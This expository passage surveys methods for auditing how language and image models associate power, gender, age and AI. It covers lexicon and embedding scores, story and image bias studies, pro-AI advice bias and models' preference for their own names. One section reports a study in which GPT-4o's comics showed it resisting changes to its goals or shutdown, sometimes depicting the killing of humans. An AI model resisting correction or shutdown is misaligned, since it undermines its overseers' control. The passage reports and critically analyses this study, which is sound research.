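| Prompts | Samples per prompt | Total outputs | Effective n | Margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
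| 36 | 30 | 1,080 | 277 | ±5.9 |
| 36 | 1,000 | 36,000 | 357 | ±5.2 |
| 108 | 10 | 1,080 | 568 | ±4.1 |
| 1,080 | 1 | 1,080 | 1,080 | ±3.0 |

With 36 prompts and r = 0.1, the effective number of samples can never exceed 360, however many the auditor draws from each prompt. An auditor with a fixed budget should therefore write more prompts and take fewer samples from each, though estimating r still requires a few repeats per prompt. The value of 0.1 is only an example, and a pilot run may well show a much higher one, particularly for a model that gives nearly the same answer every time.

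Most reports make claims about stories of this kind in general, and those claims need this correction. If the auditor only wants to know what the model does with these 36 prompts, the repeats are independent draws and the plain formula is about right.

Detecting rare associations requires larger samples. If something never occurs in 1,080 independent outputs, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/1,080, or 0.3%. With an effective sample of 277, the limit is about 1.1%. A low temperature or top-p can also hide an outcome that has a fair probability under the model, as with the names in the mentoring stories.

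### Scoring verbs and words

People can read a few hundred stories and judge who holds power in each, but half a million stories require automatic measures. One group of these measures uses connotation frames, which record what a verb implies about its subject and object. Field, Bhat and Tsvetkov (2019), in *Contextual Affective Analysis*, give the example "She amuses him". The verb implies that she has high agency, because she is the one acting, but that he has more power, presumably because she is trying to please him.

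A verb lexicon scores these implications. For power, a verb gets +1 if it implies that its subject has more power than its object, −1 if it implies the reverse and 0 if it implies neither. The subject receives that score and the object receives its opposite. For agency, only the subject gets a score. In "She amuses him", she scores +1 for agency and −1 for power, and he scores +1 for power. A character's overall score is the average over all the verbs attached to them.

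The usual lexicon, which Sap and colleagues published in 2017, covers 1,714 verbs for power and 2,104 for agency. Field and colleagues applied such lexicons to 27,602 news articles about #MeToo, the movement against sexual harassment, and found that they covered fewer than 30% of the verbs. A verb's meaning also depends on its context. "Push" describes force in "She pushed him away" but not in a sentence about a movement that pushes society to find the right words. Field and colleagues therefore trained a classifier to score each verb in its sentence, using embeddings that change with the surrounding words.

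Two people read 30 articles mentioning the comedian Aziz Ansari and ranked the people and institutions in them by power. Both versions were then tested on whether they could identify the more powerful member of 49 pairs. The plain lexicon was right 57.1% of the time, slightly less often than a simple count of who was mentioned more (59.1%). The version with context was right 71.4% of the time, and neither annotator alone did better than 83.7%. The improvement from adding context is only seven pairs, so its size is uncertain. But the test gives little reason to trust the plain lexicon, since random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

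Some of these errors came from the earlier steps. In the first ten articles, Field and colleagues found 28 people and institutions that occurred at least three times, while their software found only four. Short generated stories with two named characters should cause fewer such errors, but they don't solve the more basic problem that verbs carry little information about rank. For example, a queen who waits and listens may score lower than the courtier who flatters her.

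Other measures use ratings of individual words. The NRC-VAD lexicon, which Saif Mohammad published in 2018, gives about 20,000 English words a dominance rating from 0 (weak) to 1 (powerful and in control), based on people's judgments. An auditor can average the ratings of the verbs and adjectives that describe a character.

Many words are not in any list, so researchers estimate their scores with embeddings. They take the average embedding of a set of powerful words, subtract the average embedding of a set of powerless words, and measure how closely a new word points in the resulting direction:

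score(w) = cos[e(w), mean e(powerful words) − mean e(powerless words)]

Here e(w) is the embedding of the word w, and cos is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. Huang, Vishnubhotla and Rudzicz (2024), in *The GPT-WritingPrompts Dataset*, built such an axis from the words with the highest and lowest dominance ratings. For words they had left out, the scores correlated with people's ratings at 0.76, compared with 0.34 when they measured only how close a word was to the powerful words. The subtraction matters because powerful and powerless words have a lot in common. "Master" and "servant", for example, are both about rank, so both lie fairly close to other words about rank.

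The 0.76 applies to single words, however. Huang and colleagues did not test whether the scores for whole characters match readers' impressions, and an axis can go badly wrong at that step. Alshaalan, Albaker and colleagues (2026), in *Same Lesson, Different Story*, provide an example. They had four models write about 13,000 short stories from proverbs, either in the proverb's own language or through a translation into another of 15 languages. Their axis uses only six words: "dominant", "leader" and "control" at one end, and "weak", "victim" and "oppressed" at the other. Each entity in a story gets this score, where v stands for an embedding:

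S(entity) = v(entity) · v(powerful) − v(entity) · v(powerless)

With translated proverbs, those who act in the stories scored about the same, and those who are acted upon scored lower. But the entities with notable shifts include "control", "guidance", "struggle", "hardship" and "pity", which are not characters. "Control" is also one of the words that define the axis, so it scores high regardless of who has control. Alshaalan and colleagues also report that power shifted in 69% of 500 top-ranked story pairs, but they selected those pairs partly for such changes, so the figure is not a general rate.

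Reading the pairs of stories is more informative than scoring them for power. For the English proverb "Ignorance is bliss", one story was about an AI entrepreneur who discovers hidden risks in a system already in use. The story from a translation of the proverb was about a traditional artist who learns new techniques. A power score would miss the most interesting difference, that only the first story involves technology. This is a single hand-picked pair, so it doesn't show how often that happens.

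### Comparing the scores with human readers

In *Once Upon a Bias*, Muthukumarana, Godaliyadda and colleagues (2026) ran one of the few direct tests of such scores on generated stories. They asked 16 models for bedtime stories of 100 to 200 words, using prompts that differed only in the narrator, the family's country of origin and whether the listener was a son or a daughter. Removing refusals and failed outputs left 62,873 stories. They then counted words from published dictionaries of agency and communion (warmth and concern for others).

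Stories for sons had 34.9 agency words per 1,000, compared with 32.1 in stories for daughters. Communion words were less common in stories for sons, at 46.0 per 1,000 compared with 49.3 for daughters. When Muthukumarana and colleagues pooled the models, the direction was the same for all 35 countries. But the difference in agency is only about one extra word in every two or three stories, which few parents would notice.

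Three people then read 50 matched pairs of stories and judged which story in each pair emphasized each of several qualities more. They agreed well, at 0.76 to 0.80 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The table shows how well the differences in word counts matched their ratings.

| Quality | Correlation with readers |
|---|---|
| Communion and warmth | 0.67 |
| Agency and assertiveness | 0.25 |
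| Family and domestic life | 0.12 |
| Ability and problem-solving | 0.04 |

Only the correlation for communion was distinguishable from zero. This limits the dictionaries' use in audits of power, because agency is the closest of the four to power and the dictionary hardly captured it. The problem is probably that the dictionaries count words across the whole story, whichever character they describe. Kind words make a story feel warm no matter whom they describe. But if a dragon decides, fights and commands while the child hides under the bed, the story is full of agency words even though the child has no agency. Muthukumarana and colleagues therefore treat their large-scale results as differences in vocabulary, not in what the characters do.

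An alternative is to have another language model read the stories, since it can follow the plot, tell the dragon from the child and take account of rank. Muthukumarana and colleagues gave the same 50 pairs and criteria to a model they list as GPT Astra-6. Its agreement with the readers on the four qualities in the table was only between 0.18 and 0.36, on the same scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

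The three readers were all between 18 and 25, had engineering backgrounds and spoke Sinhala as their first language. Other readers' scores might have matched the model's more often, so the disagreement does not prove that the model's scores were wrong. But it does show that a judge model should be checked against human readers before it replaces them. The check takes little work compared with the rest of an audit. A few people score perhaps 100 outputs, and the auditor reports how closely the judge's scores for power match theirs. Agreement on warmth or tone does not show that the judge scores power as readers do.

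Narrower questions would probably help too. People and models asked "Who has more power?" have to decide whether to judge by rank, money or initiative. "Who gives an order that somebody follows?", "Who makes the final decision?" and "Who could switch the machine off?" have answers that a reader can point to in the text, and they separate power over others, authority and control.

### Stories with a weaker character

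The most extensive count of power in generated stories avoids most of these scoring problems, because its prompts assign the roles and the model only supplies the characters. *Language Models Generate Widespread Intersectional Biases in Narratives*, by Shieh, Vassel and colleagues, gives a fuller account of the 500,000 stories from 2023 in which John mentors Priya. Each of its 50 scenarios has a power-neutral and a power-laden version. In one scenario, the neutral version is about an American student who excels in science class, and the power-laden version is about an American star student who mentors a struggling one.

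Their measure is the subordination ratio:

subordination ratio = share of weaker characters who belong to a group / share of stronger characters who belong to it

A ratio of 1 means the group is equally common in both roles, and a ratio above 1 means it is more common in the weaker one. The table shows the counts for five names in the classroom stories. The last column gives the same kind of ratio for each name, dividing its count in the weaker role by its count in the stronger one.

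| Name | Neutral | Stronger | Weaker | Weaker ÷ stronger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarah | 11,699 | 10,925 | 5,939 | 0.54 |
| John | 5,915 | 5,239 | 3,005 | 0.57 |
| Maria | 550 | 364 | 13,580 | 37 |
| Jamal | 9 | 40 | 211 | 5.3 |
| Juan | 8 | 12 | 2,213 | 184 |

The models wrote 75,000 classroom stories in each version. Maria appeared in fewer than 1% of the neutral stories, but she was the struggling student in about 18% of the stories that included one. An auditor who saw only the neutral stories might conclude that the models rarely use the name. Comparing the two versions shows that they use it readily for a struggling student.

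The neutral version is an imperfect control, though. Its student is American and excels, just like the star student in the other version, so Sarah and John unsurprisingly dominate both. Only the struggling student is not described as American. Part of Maria's jump may therefore come from the absence of that word rather than from the weaker role. This fits Nguyen and colleagues' finding that the pattern for foreign characters largely depends on having an American in the stronger role.

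To go from names to groups, Shieh and colleagues estimated how likely a person with each first name is to be of a given race, using sources such as Florida's voter records. Their first calculation counts each name fractionally, so Maria counts as 72.3% Latina and John as 88% White. On this measure, Asian women had a ratio of 3.75 in workplace stories and 2.18 in stories about relationships, but only 0.45 in the classroom. Asian men had a ratio of 7.70 in the classroom. White women did best in the classroom (0.25), and White men did best at work (0.69).

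A second calculation uses only names above a given likelihood, repeats this for every threshold from 1% to 100%, and takes the median. It produces much larger numbers, such as 352 for Asian women in Claude 2.0's workplace stories and 1,309 for Latino students in its classroom stories. Fractional counting understates the difference, because each of the thousands of Johns also counts as a small part of a Black, Latino or Asian man. The second calculation avoids this but overstates the difference, because it often divides by a number close to zero, which also makes the result depend on the sample size.

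In Priya's workplace stories, the ratio is 490 to 0, which is undefined. For names with a zero, Shieh and colleagues use a standard correction that adds a small amount to each count. Adding one, for example, gives 491/1 = 491. With a tenth as many stories, the same behaviour would give 50/1 = 50. "Hundreds of times more likely" therefore means little more than that the other outcome hardly ever occurred, and the raw counts show this more clearly.

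The direction of the pattern is much more certain than its size. In the second calculation, characters from minority groups were more common in the weaker role in 104 of 120 combinations of model, setting, race and gender, compared with 1 of 30 for White characters.

An auditor can examine financial power separately in these stories. The man was the financially stronger partner in 66.4% of the 14,282 stories where a heterosexual couple had unequal finances. Women, however, were usually the star students. A single "power by gender" score across all the stories would have averaged these results into something close to balance.

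### Stories without assigned roles

When the prompt does not assign roles, researchers have to rely on the weaker scoring methods. Huang and colleagues took 97,219 story ideas from a Reddit forum, where users had already written 272,600 stories based on them, and had GPT-3.5 write 206,226 more. They treated the character with the most mentions as the protagonist and scored that character with the embedding axis. These are the average power scores, in standard deviations from the overall mean:

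| Protagonist | Human writers | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Male | −0.38 | 0.39 |
| Female | −0.45 | 0.24 |

GPT-3.5 gave its protagonists considerably more power than people did. Some of that difference may come from its much more positive language, since words for power tend to be positive. Positive language doesn't explain the gap between men and women, because female protagonists were described more positively than male ones and still scored lower for power. That gap was about twice as large in GPT-3.5's stories (0.15) as in people's (0.07). But on the dominance ratings, which should measure nearly the same thing, the gaps were 0.08 and 0.06. So the study is evidence that GPT-3.5 reproduced a human bias, but only weak evidence that it made the bias worse.

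*Despite her age, Margaret was eager to make a change* (Sojib, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) studied 594 stories from Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 and the older Llama 3.1 70B. Each prompt asked for a story about one of 22 everyday topics "for" an older adult, a younger adult or simply a person. Six of the topics were about technology, including online banking and automated systems. Claude Opus 5.5 recorded each protagonist's age, who solved the main problem and who helped, without access to the name of the model that wrote the story or the age given in the prompt.

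When the prompt mentioned only "a person", the protagonists' median age was 30, and 6% were between 40 and 59. Most of these ages are the judge's estimates, but the median was also 30 in the stories that state an age. Fifteen of the 198 protagonists were 60 or older, all of them in Gemini's stories and most in stories about civic life or technology.

Older protagonists solved the main problem themselves in 46% of their stories, compared with 57% for younger ones, but Sojib and colleagues report that this difference is not statistically significant. They generated three stories per prompt with each model and correctly grouped these in the analysis. If they had treated all 396 stories as independent, the difference would have looked significant (p ≈ 0.03).

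A younger person helped the protagonist in about 55% of the stories about older adults, while someone of the same age did so in only 8%. The word "for" in the prompt may have contributed to this, since "a story about online banking for an older adult" could also mean an instructive story meant for an older reader.

The researchers also read many of the stories and found a difference that did not show up in the counts. Younger characters used technology to get ahead, as when an analyst taught himself to program and automated his repetitive work. Older characters more often received technology meant to keep them safe or independent, and sometimes it took decisions away from them. In one of Gemini's stories, an automated refrigerator tells its owner that it has locked the protein drawer "for your protection". If the owner eventually gets the drawer open, a judge that records who solved the problem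 will credit the owner, even though the machine controlled the food for most of the story. An audit of technology and control needs a separate question about who decides what the machine does.

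## Reading power and technology in generated images

A picture of a leader has to show a particular person, clothing and setting, while a story can leave the leader's gender, age and surroundings unstated. De Rosa Palmini, Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Instantiation of Human Values in Image Generation*, point out that a language model can describe several kinds of success in one answer, while an image model has to settle on one scene. An auditor can therefore record details from nearly every image that many stories omit.

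These answers are forced, however, so they can exaggerate a slight tendency, as they can in a word-list test. Images also show some kinds of power much better than others. Rank has visible signs, such as a uniform or a large desk, but a picture of a server room doesn't show which person there has the password.

### Default images

An image model always returns a picture, even for words it never learned. When it doesn't understand a prompt, it can produce a default image, which recurs with small variations across many unrelated prompts. In *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation*, Simonen, Kiviniemi and colleagues (2026) gave the commercial generator Midjourney 130 prompts that it was unlikely to know, including invented names, misspelt words, web addresses, and words in Finnish and Tagalog. They identified ten defaults among the 520 images it produced. One, which they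 call "Lady-Birdhead", is a portrait of a woman with a bird on her head in place of a hat.

Their explanation is that a familiar word directs the model to a particular region of its internal space of visual concepts, while an unfamiliar word gives it little direction, so it uses generic patterns. Adding a single familiar word to the prompt is often enough to move the image away from the default. This account is plausible, but they could not measure it because Midjourney is a closed system.

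Defaults can mislead an audit of power. Suppose an auditor enters "johtaja", the Finnish word for "leader", and gets dreamy portraits of women with birds. Before concluding that the model links Finnish leaders with women, the auditor should enter "hevonen" (horse) and a few nonsense strings. If the same woman appears, she is a default that doesn't depend on the word's meaning. If the model did associate leaders with women, they would appear for "leader", "boss" and "ruler" but not for "horse".

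Simonen and colleagues also searched for defaults in 757,728 images, which Midjourney had made from 189,432 short prompts by its users:

1. Turn each image into an embedding and group the images whose embeddings are very close, keeping groups of at least three.
2. Discard a group if any one word occurs in half or more of its prompts.
3. Discard a group if its prompts are too similar in meaning (an average similarity above 0.3).

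The remaining groups are candidates for default images. An auditor looking for associations should keep the groups that the third step discards, because they contain similar pictures from prompts that mean much the same thing but share few words, such as "a boss" and "the person in charge". The researchers chose the cut-off of 0.3 by looking at the results, so it may not suit another model.

### Powerful and powerless people in 2022

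*A Friendly Face* (Fraser, Kiritchenko and Nejadgholi, 2023) examines portraits generated by DALL-E 2, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion in October 2022. The prompts used 16 pairs of opposite adjectives, such as "portrait of a powerful person" and the same for a powerless one. Six of the pairs describe what psychologists call agency, which here covers power, status, dominance, wealth, confidence and competitiveness. Each system produced 408 images, 12 for each adjective and 24 of simply "a person". The three researchers each rated the apparent gender, skin colour and age of the person in every image, and averaged their ratings. They agreed well on gender (0.75 to 0.92, where 1 is perfect) and less well on skin colour (0.54 to 0.64), partly because the lighting varied.

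Surveys of stereotypes in North America suggested that high-agency adjectives would produce images of lighter-skinned, older men. Only Midjourney clearly matched this expectation on gender, drawing more men for words such as "high-status" and "dominating" and more women for words such as "powerless". DALL-E 2 drew mostly men for both high-agency and low-agency words, so an auditor who looked only at its images of powerful people would have mistaken its general tendency to draw men for an association between men and power. Stable Diffusion also drew more men overall, but it leaned towards light-skinned women for some adjectives, including "powerful". The clearest pattern common to all three systems was that "poor" tended to produce darker-skinned men.

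Fraser and colleagues call these results preliminary. With 12 images per adjective, a result for "powerful" alone could easily be due to chance. Midjourney's gender difference is more reliable because it pools all six pairs, but that also means it isn't specifically about power over others. The prompts also differed between systems. The researchers added the name of a colour film to the Midjourney and Stable Diffusion prompts to get realistic photographs, and this may have influenced who appeared.

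### What had changed by 2026

De Rosa Palmini and colleagues included the same pair, "a powerful person" and "a powerless person", in a much larger test of newer models. They generated 28,000 images, 50 for each of 140 prompts with each of four models: Stable Diffusion 3.5, FLUX.2, Qwen-Image and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. Another model described the people, clothing, objects, setting and action in each image, and software grouped the descriptions into 121 recurring scenes. The researchers checked 100 descriptions by hand and judged 83 suitably detailed and 17 correct but vague.

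The most frequent scene for "a powerful person" was a man in a suit sitting at an office desk. For "an authoritative person" it was a group of men in suits standing around a desk (54.8% of images), although the prompt mentions only one person. This looks like a strong association between power and men in offices, until one compares it with the results for other prompts:

| Prompt | Share showing a man in a suit at an office desk |
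|---|---|
| A capable person | 65.0% |
| A successful person | 62.0% |
| A law-abiding person | 47.0% |
| A powerful person | 41.6% |
| An obedient person | 34.1% |
| A healthy person | 30.2% |

The man at the desk appears nearly as often for obedient people as for powerful ones, and even more often for law-abiding people. The models presumably recognize all of these words, so he is not a default image in the strict sense, but he seems to represent a respectable adult in general. An auditor should therefore report how much more often a scene appears for prompts about power than for other prompts, as well as how often it appears.

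Men appeared in 60.6% of the images for positive prompts and 84.8% of those for negative ones, such as "an unsuccessful person". These totals cover all 70 pairs of opposite prompts, not just those about powerlessness, but they are a reason to count the men in images of powerless people before drawing conclusions from a high share of men in images of powerful people. They also differ from Midjourney's pattern in 2022, when low-agency words produced more women.

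To measure how varied the scenes were, De Rosa Palmini and colleagues calculated an effective number of situations:

effective number = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …)

Each p is the share of images that show one kind of situation. If every image shows the same kind, the result is 1, and if the images divide equally among three kinds, it is 3. For social power, the models averaged 3.26, compared with 16.97 for people in an earlier survey in the United Kingdom and India. The models probably show a narrower range of situations, but the comparison exaggerates the difference because the survey asked each person for several situations in which power is important. That encourages varied answers, and it is a different task from picturing a powerful person.

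The researchers also tested whether asking for "a person" had shaped the results. When they instead used prompts such as "an image representing success", the share of images with a single figure fell from 90.4% to 78.4%, while settings and clothing changed little.

Studies of how image models depict occupations show uneven progress toward gender balance. In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (2026) generated 8,000 images of people in 20 occupations, including chief executive and judge, with four successive versions of Stable Diffusion. The share of men was 77.0% in version 1.5, 77.3% in 2.1, 81.0% in SDXL and 70.1% in 3 Medium, so only the last version improved on the first. They also report 68.5% men for OpenAI's GPT-image-1 in five occupations, compared with 84.5% for the Stable Diffusion models. The GPT-image-1 test used only 100 images, so the exact share would have to be a whole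 percentage, and the reported figure is at best approximate.

The picture of a leader may also depend on the model. *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* (2025) reports that Grok-2 and SDXL drew chief executives as older White men, while FLUX, Gemini and DALL-E 3 drew White or Asian women. But *Hidden Bias in the Machine* (Porikli and Porikli, 2025) reports that 98% of the people Flux-1 drew in high-income roles, including chief executives, were men, compared with 79% in low-income roles. The two tests may have used different versions or prompts, but the second is the better guide to what FLUX usually draws because it counted many images, while the first relied on looking at examples.

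Equal numbers don't guarantee equal treatment either. In *The Digital Mirror*, Leppälampi, Hyrynsalmi and Vanhala (2025) asked two generators for images of people in a wide range of occupations. The usable images from one, Ideogram, showed 153 women and 138 men, so it would pass a simple count. But 74.5% of the women were smiling, compared with 33.3% of the men, and the men more often looked focused on their work (39.1% against 15.7%). DALL-E 3 drew only 39 women in 311 images, and they also smiled more than the men. Smiles show warmth rather than rank, so an audit of power should also record who is speaking, who is listening and who is operating the equipment.

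### Pictures of AI and robots

There seems to be no good recent count of how image models depict AI. In an early test, *Generative AI models generate AI hype* found that over 90% of Stable Diffusion's images for prompts about AI contained humanoids or otherwise promoted hype. Because this figure counts both visible humanoids and images judged to promote hype in other ways, it doesn't show how common the humanoids were. Humanoid robots are also very common in stock pictures of AI, so the model may simply have reproduced its training data.

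De Rosa Palmini and colleagues found a more surprising case. For one of the values related to security, the most frequent picture was of a man who looked like a cyborg or robot in a city, although the prompts did not mention technology. This may be a quirk of one prompt, but auditors should follow up on links like this.

A useful coding scheme would record separately what the AI looks like (a humanoid, a device, a screen or a data centre), whether a person is present, and which of them directs the other. The auditor should apply the same scheme to pictures of ordinary machines, such as tractors and printers. If the models also put faces on printers, a face on an AI is weak evidence of how they represent AI in particular.

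### GPT-4o's comics about being shut down

An exploratory study from April 2025 used images to examine how GPT-4o depicts itself. GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, was one of the first language models to generate images itself instead of writing a prompt for a separate image model. The researchers asked it what would happen if OpenAI changed its goals or shut it down. They asked for the answer as ordinary text, as an image of a typewritten response, or as a comic. They turned off personalisation so that earlier conversations would not influence the results.

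Across seven prompts, with about 30 samples per format, typewritten images and comics were both much more likely than text to express emotions or preferences. When asked about being shut down, GPT-4o expressed sadness in 2 of 12 text answers, 9 of 12 typewritten images and 11 of 12 comics. The difference between text and comics is unlikely to be due to chance, even with so few samples. But with only about four samples per wording, the 12 answers cover few ways of asking the question.

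The results for changed goals were similar but less consistent. In text, GPT-4o usually replied that it had no goals or preferences. In comics, it often drew itself resisting the change, and the researchers rated eight comics for tone and found them all negative. When the question said that "someone" rather than OpenAI was trying to change its goals, the model often resisted in text too, apparently to remain helpful, harmless and honest. Comics about making it less harmless sometimes depicted killing all humans. The researchers did not count this as resistance, because the model was depicting the new goal rather than opposing it. Telling the model that the goal was wrong reduced the effect somewhat.

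Some of GPT-4o's comics were gloomy, but they tended to be positive when the researchers asked about "yourself" or "life". The researchers could not reproduce several comics that had spread on social media. Their own comics about humanity's future after human-level AI arrives were mostly neutral or positive, and those about censorship by OpenAI were neutral. A widely shared set about the model's "lived experience" had been made with substantial personalisation. The researchers suspect that most such images online are hand-picked or the result of prompts that viewers cannot see.

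The study suggests that images might be a more "honest" way to test what a model is inclined to do. That depends on why the images were sadder than the text. Two things changed between a text answer and a comic, since a comic is both an image and a story:

| | Text | Image |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | Sad in 2 of 12 | Sad in 9 of 12 (typewritten response) |
| Story | No count reported | Sad in 11 of 12 (comic) |

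One possible explanation is that OpenAI's safety training covered images less thoroughly than text. Post-training may have taught GPT-4o to deny having feelings in writing but not in pictures. The typewritten responses are the best evidence for this, because they are direct answers and still came out sad. To test it properly, researchers would need a model that generates both text and images, in versions from before and after post-training. If the explanation is right, text and images should be about equally sad before post-training, and the text should change much more afterwards. With a closed model, an auditor could ask about other subjects that post-training teaches the model to write about cautiously, such as political opinions, and check whether it is again less cautious in images. Even if the explanation is right, less training does not make the images more reliable evidence of feelings,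 because the model may be drawing what human stories say about machines that face shutdown.

GPT-4o may also have been playing a role. A character facing shutdown can be drawn as sad whatever the model's own inclinations. An auditor could test this by requesting comics in which a company shuts down a competitor's assistant, a fictional robot or an old office printer. If the printer is sad as often as the GPT-4o character, the sadness is weak evidence of how the model represents itself. If only the GPT-4o character is sad, the model may still have learned a role for itself, and the auditor would have to look at its behaviour. The study measured only the model's expressed preferences, not its choices, as its researchers acknowledge.

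A third possible explanation is the conventions of comics, which often have strong emotions and a dramatic ending. Asking GPT-4o to write the script of a comic without drawing it would test this and fill the missing cell in the table. If the scripts are as sad as the comics, the story form is enough to produce the sadness, and the comics provide no evidence about images in particular. Flow charts of a shutdown would test the reverse, an image without a story. The comics about "life" are a weak control because nothing in that subject has to end. A comic about a shop closing for good would be a better control because it has an ending but no AI. Typewritten notes may have conventions of their own, because people often associate them with confessions and farewells, so the auditor should also try a printed form or a page from a manual.

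## Measuring how models favour AI and the companies that make it

Many people ask chatbots what to study, where to invest or which product to buy. A model that associates AI with success may steer them towards AI even when their question doesn't mention it. But AI has been growing fast, so an auditor who finds it at the top of every list still has to show that the ranking is unjustified. A preference for the model's own maker is also difficult to measure, because it can depend on which company the model has been told made it.

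### AI in open-ended advice

In *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) asked 11 models 20 questions, such as "What are the top 5 fields to study right now?", each in five wordings. Each question asked for a ranked list of five recommendations. The models included GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, with reasoning switched off or minimised. A program counted a recommendation as AI if it contained a term such as "AI", "machine learning" or "prompt engineering".

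| Subject | Lists that included AI | Average position when included |
|---|---|---|
| Startups | 99.3% | 1.02 |
| Study | 98.5% | 1.07 |
| Careers | 61.5% | 1.74 |
| Investment | 41.5% | 1.32 |
| All | 75.2% | 1.23 |

Trabelsi and colleagues call this prominence rather than bias, because nobody knows how often AI should appear in such a list. Their questions also favour AI, since each asks for the best or most promising options at present, and they cite work showing that this wording makes models recommend AI more often. Two of the five startup questions are about software, where a bookkeeping tool with "AI" in its name would count as an AI answer. The investment figure is more striking than it looks, because questions about asset classes and portfolio strategies leave little room for AI. AI therefore probably appeared in most of the lists about sectors and themes.

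### Salaries and degrees

Numerical estimates can be checked against a right answer, but an error about AI doesn't by itself show a bias towards AI. A model that overestimates AI salaries may overestimate all salaries. Comparing its error on AI jobs with its error on similar jobs outside AI accounts for this. Recorded salaries already include any real difference in pay, so a model that only reproduces that difference will show no extra error on AI jobs.

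Trabelsi and colleagues took their sample of jobs from applications that US employers filed to hire skilled foreign workers. They matched 1,002 jobs with AI titles to 1,002 jobs without AI titles in the same year, occupation, state, industry and wage level. They gave the models each job's title, occupation, location and industry, but not the employer or the pay. On average, the models overestimated pay by 11.0% for the AI jobs and 3.5% for the others, a difference of 7.5 percentage points. The difference was in the same direction for all 11 models, ranging from 4.6 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 18.9 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

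Matched jobs can still differ in ways that the records don't show. In a second test, the researchers took 495 pairs and gave the models each job's details twice, once with its own title and once with its partner's. The AI title raised predicted pay by 10.2%, although recorded pay was only 2.7% higher for the AI jobs. The title therefore added about 7.3% more than the recorded difference justifies (1.102 / 1.027 = 1.073). Because the swap replaces the whole title, it shows that the title alone changes the estimate but can't isolate the effect of the word "AI".

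Whether the change is too large depends on the benchmark, the "prevailing wage", which is a typical wage for an occupation, area and level of seniority. This benchmark is limited because employers must pay these workers at least the prevailing wage but often pay more. Two jobs matched on nearly the same factors that determine the prevailing wage will have similar prevailing wages, even if employers pay a machine-learning engineer far more than an ordinary programmer. The prompt asked for the job's salary, so some of the apparent bias may be correct knowledge of what employers pay. The same files record the wages employers offered, and repeating the comparison with those would help to determine whether this is the case.

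The test on degrees avoids this problem because it uses counts of degrees and other credentials that US institutions awarded. The researchers matched 304 annual records of AI programmes with 304 from neighbouring subjects such as computer science and cybersecurity. The models saw the previous year's number and estimated the current one. The error was:

error = log[(1 + predicted number) / (1 + actual number)]

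By this measure, the models overestimated AI programmes 28.5% more than the other programmes, with a plausible range of 12.8% to 46.3%. The figure was 38.9% when compared with computer science alone, which is evidence against the models favouring all technical subjects.

The 28.5% figure can't be read as the percentage of excess degrees, because about a third of the records were zero, and a guess of three for a programme that awarded no degrees counts as a fourfold overestimate. AI programmes are more often new, and new programmes often have no graduates for several years. Among programmes with a record from the previous year, the gap fell to 14.6% and was barely distinguishable from zero. The gap was also large only in 2024. All 11 models leaned towards AI, though the result was clear for only six, so the direction of the bias is much better established than its size.

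### Models that prefer their own names

In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) used the pairing task to test whether models favour themselves. Each model assigned eight good words, such as "love" and "smart", and eight bad ones, such as "war" and "failure", to its own name or a rival's. On the companies' public websites, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 favoured themselves on 87% to 98% of the words, where 50% would mean no preference. Claude sometimes declined to insult a rival and put its own name after every word, including "terrible". The researchers excluded these answers, which made up 16 of 96 attempts when the rival was Gemini. Including them lowers Claude's figure from 93% to 86%.

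Lehr and colleagues report effect sizes as Cohen's d, the average preference divided by its standard deviation across runs. Psychologists usually call 0.8 large, and the effects here ranged from 1.1 to 5.2. But a model that gives almost the same answer every time has a tiny standard deviation, so its d can be very large. One later result has a d of −37.5. The share of words is easier to interpret.

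The researchers then repeated the test on GPT-4o through the programming interface that other software uses to reach the model. Its preference vanished, at 51% over Claude (d = 0.03) and 53% over Gemini (d = 0.06). The likely reason was the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's message. On the website it began "You are ChatGPT, a large language model trained by OpenAI", while the programming interface supplied no system prompt. Without one, GPT-4o usually replied that it was based on Claude 2.0 when asked which version of Claude it was.

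In most runs, GPT-4o must have given nearly all the good words to one name and nearly all the bad ones to the other, even though its average of 51.3% is close to an even split. On a scale from −1 to 1, that average is a preference of 0.026, and dividing it by the d of 0.028 gives a standard deviation of about 0.93, close to the maximum of 1. GPT-4o favoured GPT in 120 runs and Claude in 118. The researchers switched the order of the names between runs, so it may have favoured whichever name came first. An auditor should look at the individual runs before reporting that a model has no preference.

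### Assigning a different identity

Adding the sentence about ChatGPT restored GPT-4o's preference for itself. Replacing it with "You are Gemini Flash, a large language model trained by Google" reversed the preference. The researchers ran each condition 240 times. They also tested the names of companies and their chief executives, including OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google's Sundar Pichai. The table shows the share of words in favour of the first name in each pair.

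| Model and comparison | Own identity | Rival's identity | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o: GPT over Gemini | 94.3% | 0.2% | 47% | 94 points |
| GPT-4o: OpenAI over Google | 97.9% | 10.0% | 54% | 88 points |
| GPT-4o: Altman over Pichai | 38.0% | 9.0% | 24% | 29 points |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash: Gemini over GPT | 98.9% | 55.6% | 77% | 43 points |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash: Google over OpenAI | 85.2% | 44.0% | 65% | 41 points |
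| Gemini 2.0 Flash: Pichai over Altman | 96.3% | 94.9% | 96% | 1 point |

The last two columns show whether a preference depends on the identity the model was assigned. It does when the gap is large and the average is near 50%, as with GPT-4o and OpenAI. A small gap with an average far from 50% means that the preference is fairly fixed, as with Gemini and Pichai. GPT-4o preferred Pichai to Altman even when assigned the identity of ChatGPT, so the claim that models favour their own chief executives holds only in some cases. GPT-4o's figures for that pair are also less reliable, because only 193 and 155 of the 240 runs produced usable scores.

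In January 2026, Lehr and colleagues found the same dependence on identity in four more models. Llama 3.3, Qwen3, DeepSeek v3.2 and Mistral Large 3 favoured themselves in 64% to 99% of words under their own names. Under a rival's name, they favoured their true identity in 6% to 61% of words, and only DeepSeek still favoured it overall.

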